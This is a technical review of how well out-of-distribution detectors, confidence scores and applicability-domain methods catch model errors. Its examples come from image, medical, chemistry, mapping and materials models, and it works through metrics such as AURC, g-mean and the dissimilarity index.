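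Dang and colleagues combined three image datasets, two networks and four scores to make 24 monitors. The scores were Mahalanobis distance, box monitors, softmax confidence and energy, a related confidence measure. They tested each monitor against nine threats: three sets of new classes, three kinds of image change (brightness, pixelation and blur), and three kinds of deliberate attack. They tuned each threshold in four ways, using familiar data alone or familiar data combined with the threat in question, the other eight threats, or all nine.

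The measure used for tuning had a large effect. A common choice is F1, which combines *recall* (the share of errors caught) with *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct). If 70% of the tuning examples are errors, rejecting everything gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.7 and a fairly high F1 of 0.82. In 116 of 864 early experiments, tuning for F1 produced a threshold that rejected every test input. An alternative is the *g-mean*, the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct answers accepted, which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

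Thresholds worked best when the tuning data contained familiar inputs and the specific threat that the monitor would face. Adding the other eight threats made the results worse. In the example Dang and colleagues examined, the mixture spread the scores of both right and wrong answers so widely that the best threshold for the tuning data worked poorly on the actual threat. When the threat is unknown, they recommend optimizing the g-mean on familiar data alone.

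They also found that the common convention of accepting 95% of correct answers gave fewer false alarms than tuned thresholds, as intended, but that tuning struck a better balance between catching errors and accepting correct answers. A 5% conformal rule is similar and may also be too lenient where missed errors do serious harm. Tuning to a specific threat worked best, but this is rarely possible for a safety monitor, whose main purpose is to catch problems that nobody foresaw. Even tuning on familiar data requires labels, because the engineer has to know which of the model's answers were wrong.

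## Testing alarms against errors in image and medical models

To check whether a detector's alarms fall on the model's errors, an engineer runs the model on labelled inputs that were not used for training or for setting the threshold. The engineer marks each answer right or wrong, regardless of whether the input resembles the training data, and then checks whether the detector scored the inputs with wrong answers as the most unusual. If the model outputs a quantity, as many models in chemistry and materials science do, someone must first decide how large an error counts as wrong.

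### Precision, recall and the risk–coverage curve

Recall is the share of errors that raise an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that fall on errors. Both describe a detector at one threshold, while a *risk–coverage curve* describes it at every threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model gets four of ten inputs wrong, and the errors rank 2nd, 8th, 9th and 10th from least to most unusual. The system answers the least unusual inputs first.

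| Inputs answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Error rate with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 40% |

An operator who can tolerate a 15% error rate could let the system answer seven inputs, as many as a perfect ranking would allow. An operator who needs an error rate below 10% could let it answer only one, because the system gets the second-ranked input wrong. A perfect ranking would allow six.

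Averaging the error rate over all ten coverage levels gives the area under the curve, or AURC, which is 0.258 here (lower is better). Even a perfect ranking would score 0.113, because the model makes four errors whatever the detector does. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) subtracts that minimum and compares scores by the excess, here 0.145, so that a score doesn't look better just because the network it runs on is more accurate. The paper also reports a variant, AUGRC, which divides the errors by all inputs instead of only the answered ones. An early error then counts for less. When two inputs have been answered and one answer is wrong, the risk is 1/10 instead of 1/2.

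### What a perfect detector of foreign inputs would miss

Suppose a test contains 1,000 familiar inputs, on which the model makes 50 errors, and 1,000 foreign inputs, on which it makes 500. A perfect detector of foreign inputs raises an alarm on all of them and on none of the familiar ones, so its AUROC for telling the two groups apart is 1. It catches 500 of the 550 errors, a recall of 91%, but it also rejects 500 correct answers, so its precision is 50%. Its AUROC for telling errors from correct answers is only 0.78, counting ties as half.

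Recall also depends on how common foreign inputs are. With 100 foreign inputs instead of 1,000, and the same error rates, the perfect detector would catch 50 of the 100 errors.

Guérin and colleagues ran this test on real images. They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine foreign ones, split evenly among new classes, image changes and deliberate attacks, as in Dang and colleagues' later tests. Testing these 27 pairings on two network architectures gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew the source of every image, they could simulate a perfect detector and count the errors it would miss.

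The perfect detector's median recall was below 0.93 even for new classes, where detecting foreign inputs should be most useful. Its precision there was always 1, because a network has no correct label for a new class. Both recall and precision were lower for changed images and attacks.

The figure of 0.93 is a poor guide to performance in service, because it follows from the model's accuracy and the mix of test images. If every foreign answer is wrong and the two sources supply equal numbers of images, recall is 1/(1 + e), where e is the error rate on familiar images. For the CIFAR-10 network with 93.7% accuracy, that gives 0.94. But suppose only 100 of 10,000 inputs came from new classes. The network would make about 624 errors on the other 9,900, and the perfect detector would catch 100 of 724 errors, or 14%. When foreign inputs are rare and the model is imperfect, most errors occur on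 familiar inputs, and better detection of foreign inputs will not catch them.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, softmax confidence, energy, and versions of the last two with ReAct, which clips the largest values in the network's last layer. For each pair, they tested statistically whether one monitor consistently beat the other across the 54 scenarios, first at detecting foreign images and then at detecting errors. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors but had no such clear lead at detecting foreign images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearest for detecting errors.

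A team that chose its monitor by the usual foreign-data test could therefore pick the wrong one. The error comparison also has a weakness, because Guérin and colleagues set each monitor's threshold, where it needed one, to the value that gave the best F1 on the test data. An operator could not know that value in advance.

They also tested an easy improvement, fitting the monitor only to training images that the network gets right. Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training data, but the images that the network gets wrong widen the region that the monitor treats as normal. The change raised the average recall of a simple box monitor from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain was small but consistent across the scenarios. Box monitors probably benefit more than monitors based on a mean or a covariance matrix, since a single outlying image can stretch a box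 but has much less effect on those statistics.

### When output confidence beats feature distance

The obvious alternative to a detector for catching errors is the model's own confidence. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argued that estimating uncertainty, learning a confidence score and checking inputs against the training data all serve to catch wrong predictions, and should be tested the same way. They recommended the area under the risk–coverage curve, which reflects both the model's accuracy and the quality of the score. Their benchmark covered familiar images, changed conditions and new classes, and its datasets included tissue slides. Softmax confidence was the best score or close to it in most settings. Mahalanobis distance and other scores designed to detect inputs outside the training data did better mainly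 on new classes that looked very different from that data.

In *Failure detection in medical image classification*, Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker found that no score consistently beat softmax confidence at finding errors on familiar images, and that better detection of unfamiliar images did not necessarily help find these errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that elaborate alternatives have rarely outperformed simple confidence scores at finding errors in the wider literature either.

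For example, suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes. The first feature averages −2 in one class and 2 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. Within each class, both features have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence for any input.

| Input's features | Squared distance to nearest class mean | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 50% |
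| (5, 0) | 9 | over 99.99% |
| (2, 6) | 36 | 99.97% |

The input at (0, 0) lies halfway between the classes, so the network will be wrong half the time on inputs like it, yet it has the smallest distance of the three. The input at (5, 0) is farther from the training data but also farther from the other class, so the network's answer is almost certainly right. Ranking these two inputs by confidence puts them in the correct order of risk, but ranking them by distance reverses that order. The input at (2, 6) is unusual in a direction that doesn't help tell the classes apart. If it belongs to a new class, an alarm based on distance will catch the error, but one based on confidence will miss it.

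Shin and Kim tested 19 existing scores on shifted versions of ImageNet. They used 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and a set of drawings and other renditions. All of these images belong to classes the networks were trained on. The table gives each score's average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
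|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| ViM | 0.707 | 0.776 | 0.754 |

With ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing at detecting the model's errors. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the same formula on another fine-tuned ViT had separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 almost perfectly, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

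Distance can still add something to confidence. Shin and Kim found that most of what feature distances measure is how clearly the classes separate, which confidence already reflects. The useful remainder is in directions like the second feature in the example. Their own detector, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most. In what is left, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class, counting only images that the network classified correctly. It then converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, s_r and s_m, by ranking each among its values for correctly answered validation images, and combines them:

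S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

Shin and Kim tuned the weight w on ordinary validation images and got values between 0.70 and 0.95, so CANARY relies mostly on confidence. It matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests by excess AURC, but the gains were small. On the three networks in the table, the average AUROC rose by less than 0.01, and it rose most where confidence was weakest. CANARY cannot detect an input whose features are typical of the wrong class, such as a dog that the network represents as a cat.

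Scores based on a network's features compare better with those based on its outputs when the images come from new classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on networks trained on four datasets of small images. Scores based on the output probabilities were best at detecting errors on familiar images with both architectures. The tests on foreign images included only familiar images that the network had classified correctly, so flagging errors on familiar images could not improve a score's result. With a convolutional network, scores based on the raw outputs did best when the foreign images were similar to the familiar ones, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the difference grew. With a fine-tuned ViT, the best scores were mostly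 those that measure how badly a few main directions reconstruct an input's features.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict, without foreign data, which scores would suit a network from its degree of neural collapse. A rule learned on one convolutional architecture worked well on another. But on ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViTs, the rule's shortlists were about as good as random ones of the same size. Engineers therefore still have to test the candidate scores on their own network.

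Confidence scores can fail badly on medical images. *SABRE* (2026) compares detectors of foreign images built on CLIP encoders. On tissue images, the confidence-based detectors did worse than chance, rating familiar tissue as more unusual than real outliers, while density detectors remained reliable. None of the detectors ranked images backwards on natural photographs. The test measures how well detectors recognize foreign images, not how well they catch a model's errors, so it doesn't contradict the medical results of Bernhardt's team. A hospital that expects both new kinds of tissue and difficult familiar cases may need both density and confidence scores.

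### Using two scores with two thresholds

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, assess the two jobs together. Their system answers only if an input's foreign-input score and softmax confidence each pass a threshold. The test data mix familiar images with images of new classes, and every foreign image the system answers counts as an error. The table gives the AURC for confidence alone and for confidence combined with a second score, which is ViM for the CIFAR-100 network and Mahalanobis distance for the ImageNet network. "Near" foreign images resemble the familiar ones and "far" images do not.

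| Familiar data | Foreign images | Confidence alone | With second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.368 | 0.321 |
| ImageNet | near | 0.241 | 0.226 |
| ImageNet | far | 0.098 | 0.077 |

The second score reduced the area by 13% and 21% for far images, but only by 2% and 6% for near ones.

Part of this improvement comes from how the measure is calculated. At each coverage level, it uses the pair of thresholds that gives the lowest risk on the test data, and one option is to switch the second threshold off, so adding a score can never make the result worse. In a fairer check, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, then applied them to a mixture containing MNIST digits. F1 for accepting correct answers was 26.0 with both scores, 24.4 with confidence alone and 24.9 with ReAct alone. Thresholds chosen on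 the digits themselves would have given 31.9. The second score still helped, but the gain was smaller than the loss from the change in foreign data.

The same paper reports that ViM fails when it replaces confidence. On CIFAR-100 with near foreign images, using ViM in both roles gives an F1 of 47, but elsewhere the paper reports an F1 of 60 for ViM alone on the same task. The two figures should be equal because two thresholds on one score amount to a single threshold, so the reported failure needs rechecking before anyone relies on it.

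A change in training can also improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs while making errors on familiar ones harder to detect. Training the CIFAR-100 network with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, made it slightly more accurate and better at detecting MNIST digits, but made its confidence scores less useful for ranking errors on familiar images.

### Survival predictions from medical scans

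Many medical models don't output a class. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that use a CT scan to predict how long a patient with head and neck cancer will live, or remain free of a particular kind of recurrence. These models divide the future into eight intervals and estimate the *hazard* in each, the chance that the event (death or recurrence) happens in that interval if it hasn't happened earlier.

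The data came from 2,366 patients. Zhao and colleagues split the scans by four scanner settings: pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current. For each setting, they trained on scans from the more common range, then tested on 100 held-out scans from that range and 100 from the other. For example, they tested the models trained on 2-millimetre slices on 2.5-millimetre slices as well. They trained a separate model for each setting and each of four outcomes, 16 in total.

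They measured accuracy with the C-index, which is the share of patient pairs with a known order of events in which the patient who had the event sooner also had the higher predicted risk. Guessing gives 0.5. The C-index was lower on the foreign scans for all 16 models, but the drop ranged from 0.001 to 0.299.

Nine detectors designed for classifiers barely distinguished scans unlike the training data from familiar ones, and some rated the unfamiliar scans as more familiar. Their average AUROCs for the four outcomes ranged from 0.41 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Zhao and colleagues attribute the reversals to what the network's raw outputs mean. In a classifier, a large output usually signals a confident match with a known class. In these survival models, training pushes the outputs towards large negative values because most patients have no event in the early intervals. Familiar scans produced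 the most negative outputs, so detectors that treat large values as a sign of familiarity ranked the scans in the wrong order.

Their alternative, HazardDev, adds up the differences between a patient's predicted hazards and the training averages:

HazardDev(x) = Σᵢ [h(tᵢ | x) − h̄(tᵢ)]

HazardDev's average AUROCs were between 0.56 and 0.59, better than the other detectors but still poor. Because the training averages in its formula are the same for every patient, the score ranks patients by total predicted hazard. In a clinic, a very ill patient scanned at the usual settings could set off an alarm, while an unfamiliar scan that made the model underestimate the risk would look especially normal. Reversing the energy score would have worked almost as well, and for overall survival it would have matched HazardDev's average AUROC of 0.587.

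Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the most harmful shifts were the easiest to detect. Across the 16 combinations, the correlation between the drop in C-index and HazardDev's AUROC was 0.26, and the rank correlation was 0.05. For recurrence in the region around the tumour, a change in slice thickness lowered the C-index by 0.163, but HazardDev's AUROC was only 0.52. For overall survival, a change in exposure time lowered the C-index by 0.040, yet the AUROC was higher, at 0.62.

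The weak correlation may partly reflect noise. Only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a regional recurrence, so a test group of 100 would contain about six, too few to measure a C-index precisely. The comparison also uses whole groups of patients, so it cannot show whether alarms occur for the individual patients whose predictions are wrong. The evidence that these detectors are weak is firmer, because it holds across four outcomes and, for overall survival, with a second type of network.

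### The case for flagging foreign inputs

There is a good case for detecting foreign inputs where new classes are likely. The model has no right label for a new class, so every correct alarm also catches an error. Confidence is least dependable here, as when a network confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Guérin and colleagues' objection to using the detector for new classes is that it misses errors on familiar inputs, which is a reason to add a confidence score rather than remove the detector.

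A second defence of foreign-input detectors is that a hospital can build one without labelled errors. Guérin and colleagues point out that researchers can easily grade monitors by errors, because most public foreign datasets come with labels. But an operator has no labelled errors from a scanner that doesn't exist yet. In survival prediction, the labels for today's patients may take a decade to arrive, whereas the scanner's settings are known on the day of the scan. A foreign-input detector needs only familiar data to build, so a hospital can have one running before the first unusual scan. However, the hospital can't know how well the detector will work, because any test of it also relies on foreign examples that someone thought to collect.

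Finally, an unfamiliar input can justify caution even when the model's answer is correct. The model scope includes every correct answer, even a lucky guess, and a network that guesses among ten classes will be right about a tenth of the time. A short run of correct answers is also weak evidence. If a model gets 20 out of 20 images from a new scanner right, its true error rate on that scanner could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. For the same reasons, a written operating envelope can exclude fog even if a particular landing in fog would have gone well.

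This argument is strongest when a wrong answer would do far more harm than a delay and someone is available to take over. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest referring detected failures to a human expert, and a hospital could do the same with foreign scans. Each review would also give the hospital a label it lacked. Reviewing only the alarms would measure the detector's precision but not its recall, because nobody would find the errors that raised no alarm. The hospital would also need experts to check a random sample of the scans that the system answered.

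## Testing alarms against errors in chemistry, materials and maps

Models in chemistry, materials science and mapping usually predict a quantity, such as a toxic dose or a soil property, so a detector has to find large errors instead of wrong labels. Developers in these fields have long published data-based boundaries with their models, and several teams have compared those boundaries with measured errors.

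### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists use *quantitative structure–activity relationship* (QSAR) models to predict a substance's effects, such as toxicity, from its structure. In 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for QSAR models that regulators might rely on. A model should have a defined endpoint (the effect it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of fit and predictive power, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The *applicability domain* is the range of chemicals for which the developer considers the predictions reliable. Developers need to define this domain because it is not yet realistic to expect a model to have the same low error across all of chemistry, as Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues observe in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*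 (2023).

The OECD principle lets developers choose the method. The simplest is to record the range of each *descriptor* (a number calculated from the molecule, such as its weight) and reject any molecule with a descriptor outside its range. This works like a box monitor, so it also ignores how descriptors vary together. Some developers use the convex hull instead.

For linear models, a common choice is the *leverage*

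h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where x holds the new chemical's descriptors and X holds those of the training chemicals. Leverage grows with Mahalanobis distance from the training mean. For n training chemicals and p fitted coefficients, the average training leverage is p/n, and developers often set the limit at three times that. With 100 chemicals and 5 coefficients, the limit is 0.15.

Another method measures how far a molecule is from the most similar training molecule. Software lists the fragments in both molecules and computes the *Tanimoto distance*, which is 1 minus the number of fragments they share divided by the number found in either. If two molecules have 40 and 50 fragments and share 30, they have 60 distinct fragments between them, so the distance is 1 − 30/60 = 0.5. *A hybrid framework for improving uncertainty quantification* uses the distance to the nearest training molecule, and notes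 that distance from the training data has long been used to define applicability domains.

Developers can also use the model's own uncertainty. *Constraint aware and uncertainty informed QSAR modeling of Tetrahymena pyriformis toxicity* uses a Bayesian neural network to predict toxicity to a single-celled pond organism, and the spread of the network's predictions helps define its domain. According to the paper, this spread should grow automatically for chemicals unlike the training data. Engineers still need to check that for each model, as they do for ensembles.

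### Distance inside a network and chemical error

In *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery* (2019), Janet, Duan and colleagues tested whether distance in a network's feature space predicts the size of its errors. They trained a network on 1,901 simulated molecules, each built around a metal atom, to estimate the energy difference between two spin states (arrangements of electrons) from 155 descriptors. They then ran it on 116 molecules from a database of experimentally characterised compounds, chosen to be unlike the training data. The average error on these was 8.6 kilocalories per mole, compared with 1.5 on the training data.

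About half the test molecules had errors of 5 kilocalories per mole or less, while a tenth had errors above 20. To separate these groups, Janet and colleagues ranked the molecules by distance to their nearest training examples and kept the network's predictions only for the closest ones. They measured distance between the molecules' descriptors and, separately, between the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which they call *latent distance*. Using latent distance, they could keep predictions for 76 molecules with an average error below 6, compared with 64 using descriptor distance. A stricter cutoff on latent distance left about 30 molecules with an average error of 3, whereas no cutoff on descriptor distance brought the average below 5.

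The distance is not in units of energy, so the researchers converted it into an expected error. They assumed that errors follow a bell curve whose variance starts at a baseline and grows with distance, and they fitted the baseline and the rate of growth on about 20 of the test molecules. The table compares this expected error with two kinds of model disagreement.

| Estimate of the error's standard deviation | Errors within one | Errors beyond two |
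|---|---|---|
| Latent distance, converted | 77% | 8% |
| Ensemble of ten | 44% | 23% |
| Dropout | 37% | 34% |
| Expected if the estimate is exact | 68% | 5% |

The comparison favours latent distance because its scale was set using molecules of the same foreign kind as the test molecules, while the ensemble's spread was not adjusted. All three measures correlated about equally well with the size of the error. An engineer could rescale an ensemble with the same 20 molecules, which might shrink the gap in the table. Cutoffs based on latent distance still let through fewer predictions with errors above 12 than cutoffs based on the other two measures, and this advantage doesn't depend on scale.

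Latent distance gave a better warning than the ensemble for one iron compound. The network's estimate was wrong by 33 kilocalories per mole, and the standard deviation was 17.2 from latent distance but only 4.3 from the ensemble. All the measures failed for a manganese compound, where the error was 32 and even latent distance gave a standard deviation of only 9.4.

Janet and colleagues repeated the test on small organic molecules, with 6,614 for training and about 127,000 for testing. Descriptor distance was a poor guide, with as many large errors at short distances as at long ones. Latent distance and ensemble disagreement had similar correlations with error but differed at strict settings. To keep the average error at 3.5, more than 4,200 predictions could be kept using latent distance, only about 3% of the test set, compared with 74 using the ensemble.

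The score also helped choose new training data. Adding the ten most distant metal compounds to the training set and retraining reduced the average error from 8.6 to 7.1. Leaving those ten out of the test without retraining reduced it only to 7.7, so the new examples improved predictions for other molecules too.

### The area of applicability of a map

Mapmakers face a similar problem when they sample a few places and use a model to fill in the rest. The model predicts the mapped quantity from *predictors* known everywhere, such as rainfall and temperature. A global map may cover regions with no samples, and their climate may be unlike any in the training data.

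Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed marking the *area of applicability*, where the error measured in testing should hold on average. Their method first puts all predictors on a common scale by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It then multiplies each predictor by its importance to the model, measured by how much the error grows when someone shuffles that predictor's values. This lets a predictor that the model hardly uses contribute little to the distance. The *dissimilarity index* of a location k is

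DI_k = d_k / d̄

where d_k is the distance from k to the nearest training point in this weighted space, and d̄ is the average distance between all pairs of training points. An index of 0 means that the location's predictors match a training point exactly. An index above 1 means that even the nearest training point is farther away than two training points are on average.

The threshold comes from cross-validation, in which each group of training data, or *fold*, serves once as the test set. For every training point, Meyer and Pebesma find the nearest training point in a different fold and calculate the index from that distance. These values show how far each point was from the data used to train the model when its error was measured. The threshold is the highest value after removing outliers, which are values above the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the gap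 between the 25th and 75th percentiles). If those percentiles are 0.2 and 0.4, values above 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7 are outliers.

The size of the area therefore depends on how the folds are made. Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 samples in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, nearly every point had a close neighbour in another fold, so the threshold was low and the area covered only places very similar to the samples. When they kept each cluster in one fold, the area was much larger, but the expected error was also higher.

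| Folds | Error in cross-validation | True error inside the area |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Whole clusters | 0.036 | 0.046 |

Each estimate was fairly close to the true error in its own area, though both were too low. A user who applied the error estimate from random folds to the larger area would expect less than half the true error.

To test the method more widely, Meyer and Pebesma simulated 972 mapping tasks across Europe. They generated each "true" map from climate data so that they could check the predictions everywhere. They varied the map and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 25 to 100 random samples. The prediction error agreed well with the cross-validation error inside the area of applicability and was considerably higher outside it. In one example, with true values between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while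 the prediction error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it. The predictions outside the area had no correlation with the true values.

In that example, the index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error across the whole map, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The spread of predictions among the forest's trees had a very different geographical pattern from the errors. A decision tree's prediction is constant beyond its last split, so the trees' predictions can stay close together however far an input lies from the data.

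### How closely error follows the index

A user may need a stricter limit than the average error, so Meyer and Pebesma also estimated how error rises with the index. They sorted the cross-validated predictions by index, calculated the error in a sliding window of ten predictions, and fitted a curve that could not fall as the index increased. For the clustered samples, the curve explained 82% of the variation in the windows' errors (R² = 0.82).

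That figure describes averages over ten predictions. When Meyer and Pebesma used such curves to estimate the error at each location inside the area, their estimates had an average R² of only 0.21 against the true errors over the 972 tasks. The index was therefore much better at identifying a region with an acceptable average error than at finding the bad predictions within it.

Real maps are likely to show an even weaker relationship. In a preprint of the same study, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) point out that their simulated values were a clear function of the predictors, so most errors came from gaps in the training data. In a real survey, the predictors may explain the quantity poorly even where samples are plentiful, which the index doesn't measure. They also note that a large index doesn't necessarily mean a large error, because the model may happen to be right in an unknown environment,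 though nobody has evidence that it is.

The preprint lists other weaknesses, including that the index depends on the scale of each predictor. Suppose a dry location gets 50 millimetres of rain and its nearest training point gets 100, while a wet location gets 1,200 and its nearest training point gets 1,000. The wet location is four times as far from its neighbour as the dry one is. If we take logarithms, the dry location is about four times as far from its neighbour as the wet one is. Meyer and Pebesma note that this change would leave a random forest's predictions unaffected but could greatly alter the area of applicability.

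The index also uses only the nearest training point, so a location beside one isolated sample can score the same as a location surrounded by samples. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) addresses this by reporting the local density of training points alongside the index. The software package *waywiser* (2023) makes the same area of applicability available for wider use and describes points outside it as *likely* to have larger errors.

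*On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) uses a classifier to measure how much the samples differ from the places to be mapped. The better the classifier can tell the two groups apart, the more they differ. This gives the whole mapping task a score on a continuous scale, which can help in choosing cross-validation folds but doesn't replace a score for each location.

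### Fifteen detectors on crystal data

Materials scientists search for crystals with new compositions or structures, which are the ones a model is most likely to get wrong. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested whether detectors developed mainly for image classifiers work on the graph neural networks used in this search, which represent each atom as a point in a graph.

The benchmark's five tasks are predicting refractive index, shear modulus (resistance to a change of shape), bulk modulus (resistance to compression), the formation energy of perovskites (a family of crystals), and a vibration frequency. For each task, 15 rules divide the crystals into two groups, for example by whether they contain oxygen or have a cubic structure. The larger group supplies the familiar data and the smaller one the foreign data. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng trained four network architectures on the familiar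 groups, three times each from different random starts. After they dropped divisions with fewer than 50 foreign crystals, 264 combinations of task, rule and architecture remained.

They applied 15 detectors to the features from the layer before each network's output. Cosine similarity to the nearest training crystal had the highest mean AUROC, at 0.531. It exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of the settings, and every detector's median was within 0.01 of 0.5, the AUROC for guessing. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar crystals, cosine similarity also accepted 93% of foreign ones. Two of the detectors did no better on three other ways of dividing the crystals from an earlier benchmark.

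To find out why, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng trained *probes*, classifiers that learn from labelled examples of both groups. Like Li and colleagues' oracle for images, a probe estimates how well a detector could do with the same features. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network, and their results were nearly identical. The table gives mean AUROCs for each task.

| Predicted property | Linear probe | Average of 15 detectors | Cosine similarity |
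|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Perovskite formation energy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Vibration frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 |

For refractive index and shear modulus, the features held information that the detectors missed. The paper calls this a *method bottleneck*, and better detectors could help. For the other three properties, even the probes failed, so the features appeared to hold no usable information about the groups. In this case, which the paper calls an *encoder bottleneck*, a better detector using the same features would not fix the problem.

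The averages for the first two tasks hide large differences between settings. The linear probe beat randomly shuffled labels at the 1% level in only 16 of 56 settings for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus. In a few of these, mostly where the rule concerned oxides or halides, its AUROC was close to 1. The probe's average lead over cosine similarity was only 0.03 to 0.04, too small to count as a method bottleneck under the paper's definition, which compares the probe with the average detector. Better detectors would therefore gain little in most of these settings.

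Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng attribute the difference between tasks to physics. Refractive index depends strongly on which elements a crystal contains, so a network has to keep that information to predict the index. Bulk modulus depends mostly on average bond stiffness and density, so a network can predict it without recording the chemical family. Training on a single property can compress features considerably. *Learning a chemistry-aware latent space for molecular encoding and generation* similarly warns that models trained with prediction tasks may store the target property in a few dimensions of their features.

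Another possible explanation for the useless probes is a mismatch between the group labels and the stored features. For bulk modulus and perovskite energy, the average error on foreign crystals was within 0.001 of the error on familiar ones with all four architectures. For shear modulus, it was about 26% to 32% higher. A random division of the crystals would also produce equal errors and useless probes. The groups differed in chemical composition, so the rules that divided them were not random, but mismatched labels could have the same effect. Anyone building on the encoder explanation should first confirm that the labels and features match in the published data.

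### What the crystal benchmark shows about errors

A low AUROC matters less if the model predicts the foreign crystals well. The networks had a larger average error on the foreign group than on the familiar one in only 153 of the 264 settings. In the other 111, an alarm on every foreign crystal would have rejected a group that the network predicted at least as accurately. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng acknowledge that a group defined by a rule is not necessarily foreign to the training data. Highly symmetrical crystals, for instance, tended to lie near its centre.

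They then tested whether detectors work better where the harm is greater. For each setting, they compared a detector's AUROC with the logarithm of the ratio of foreign to familiar error. In the 153 settings where the foreign error was larger, this log ratio explained 45% of the variation in cosine similarity's AUROC, and the fitted AUROC rose by 0.18 with each doubling of the error ratio. Over all 264 settings, it explained 27%. For Mahalanobis distance, it explained only 21% of the variation in the 153 settings.

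These figures compare whole groups, so they do not show whether alarms fall on the individual crystals with the worst predictions. An engineer also can't use the error ratio to decide in advance whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires the correct answers for the foreign crystals.

In a separate test of individual predictions, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng withheld the networks' predictions for the crystals with the most unusual scores and calculated the area under the risk–coverage curve, using the size of the error as the risk. They scaled the result so that 0 means withholding predictions at random and 1 means withholding those with the largest errors first. The table shows the average for the eight detectors tested, from one training run of each network, next to their AUROCs for detecting foreign crystals.

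| Detector | AUROC for foreign crystals | Share of the gap to ideal abstention closed |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA (error in reconstructing the features) | 0.512 | 37% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.512 | 36% |
| Isolation forest (ease of separation by random cuts) | 0.502 | 35% |
| Local outlier factor (density compared with neighbours) | 0.526 | 35% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.513 | 34% |
| One-class SVM (a fitted boundary) | 0.496 | 32% |
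| Normalizing flow | 0.520 | 29% |
| Length of the feature vector | 0.500 | 14% |

Isolation forest separated the groups no better than chance, yet it achieved about a third of the possible improvement. Its score must therefore be related to error in a way that has little to do with the rule that divided the crystals, perhaps because both groups contain unusual crystals. The near-chance AUROCs here understated how well the detectors catch errors, whereas high AUROCs for foreign data in image tests often overstated it. Still, even the best detector achieved only just over a third of the possible improvement, which is too little for an operator to rely on it alone.

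### Errors in learned simulators

Engineers also train networks to simulate physical systems. The network predicts the next state from the current one, then takes its own prediction as the next input, so small errors accumulate. *Round-Trip Consistency* (Scheinker, 2026) describes a single diffusion model trained to run such a simulation forward or backward in time. The score is the distance between the starting state and the state the model reaches after running forward a number of steps and then backward the same number. This checks whether the model is consistent with itself, without comparing the input to the training data.

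Scheinker tested the score on simulations of magnetised plasma. A formula fitted on training runs converted the score into an expected error, which was within a factor of 1.14 of the true error for 68% of predictions from 50 held-out runs. For a formula that used only the number of steps, the factor was 1.41. Declining the 20% of predictions with the highest expected error reduced the average error by 15%, compared with 5% when choosing which to decline by the number of steps alone.

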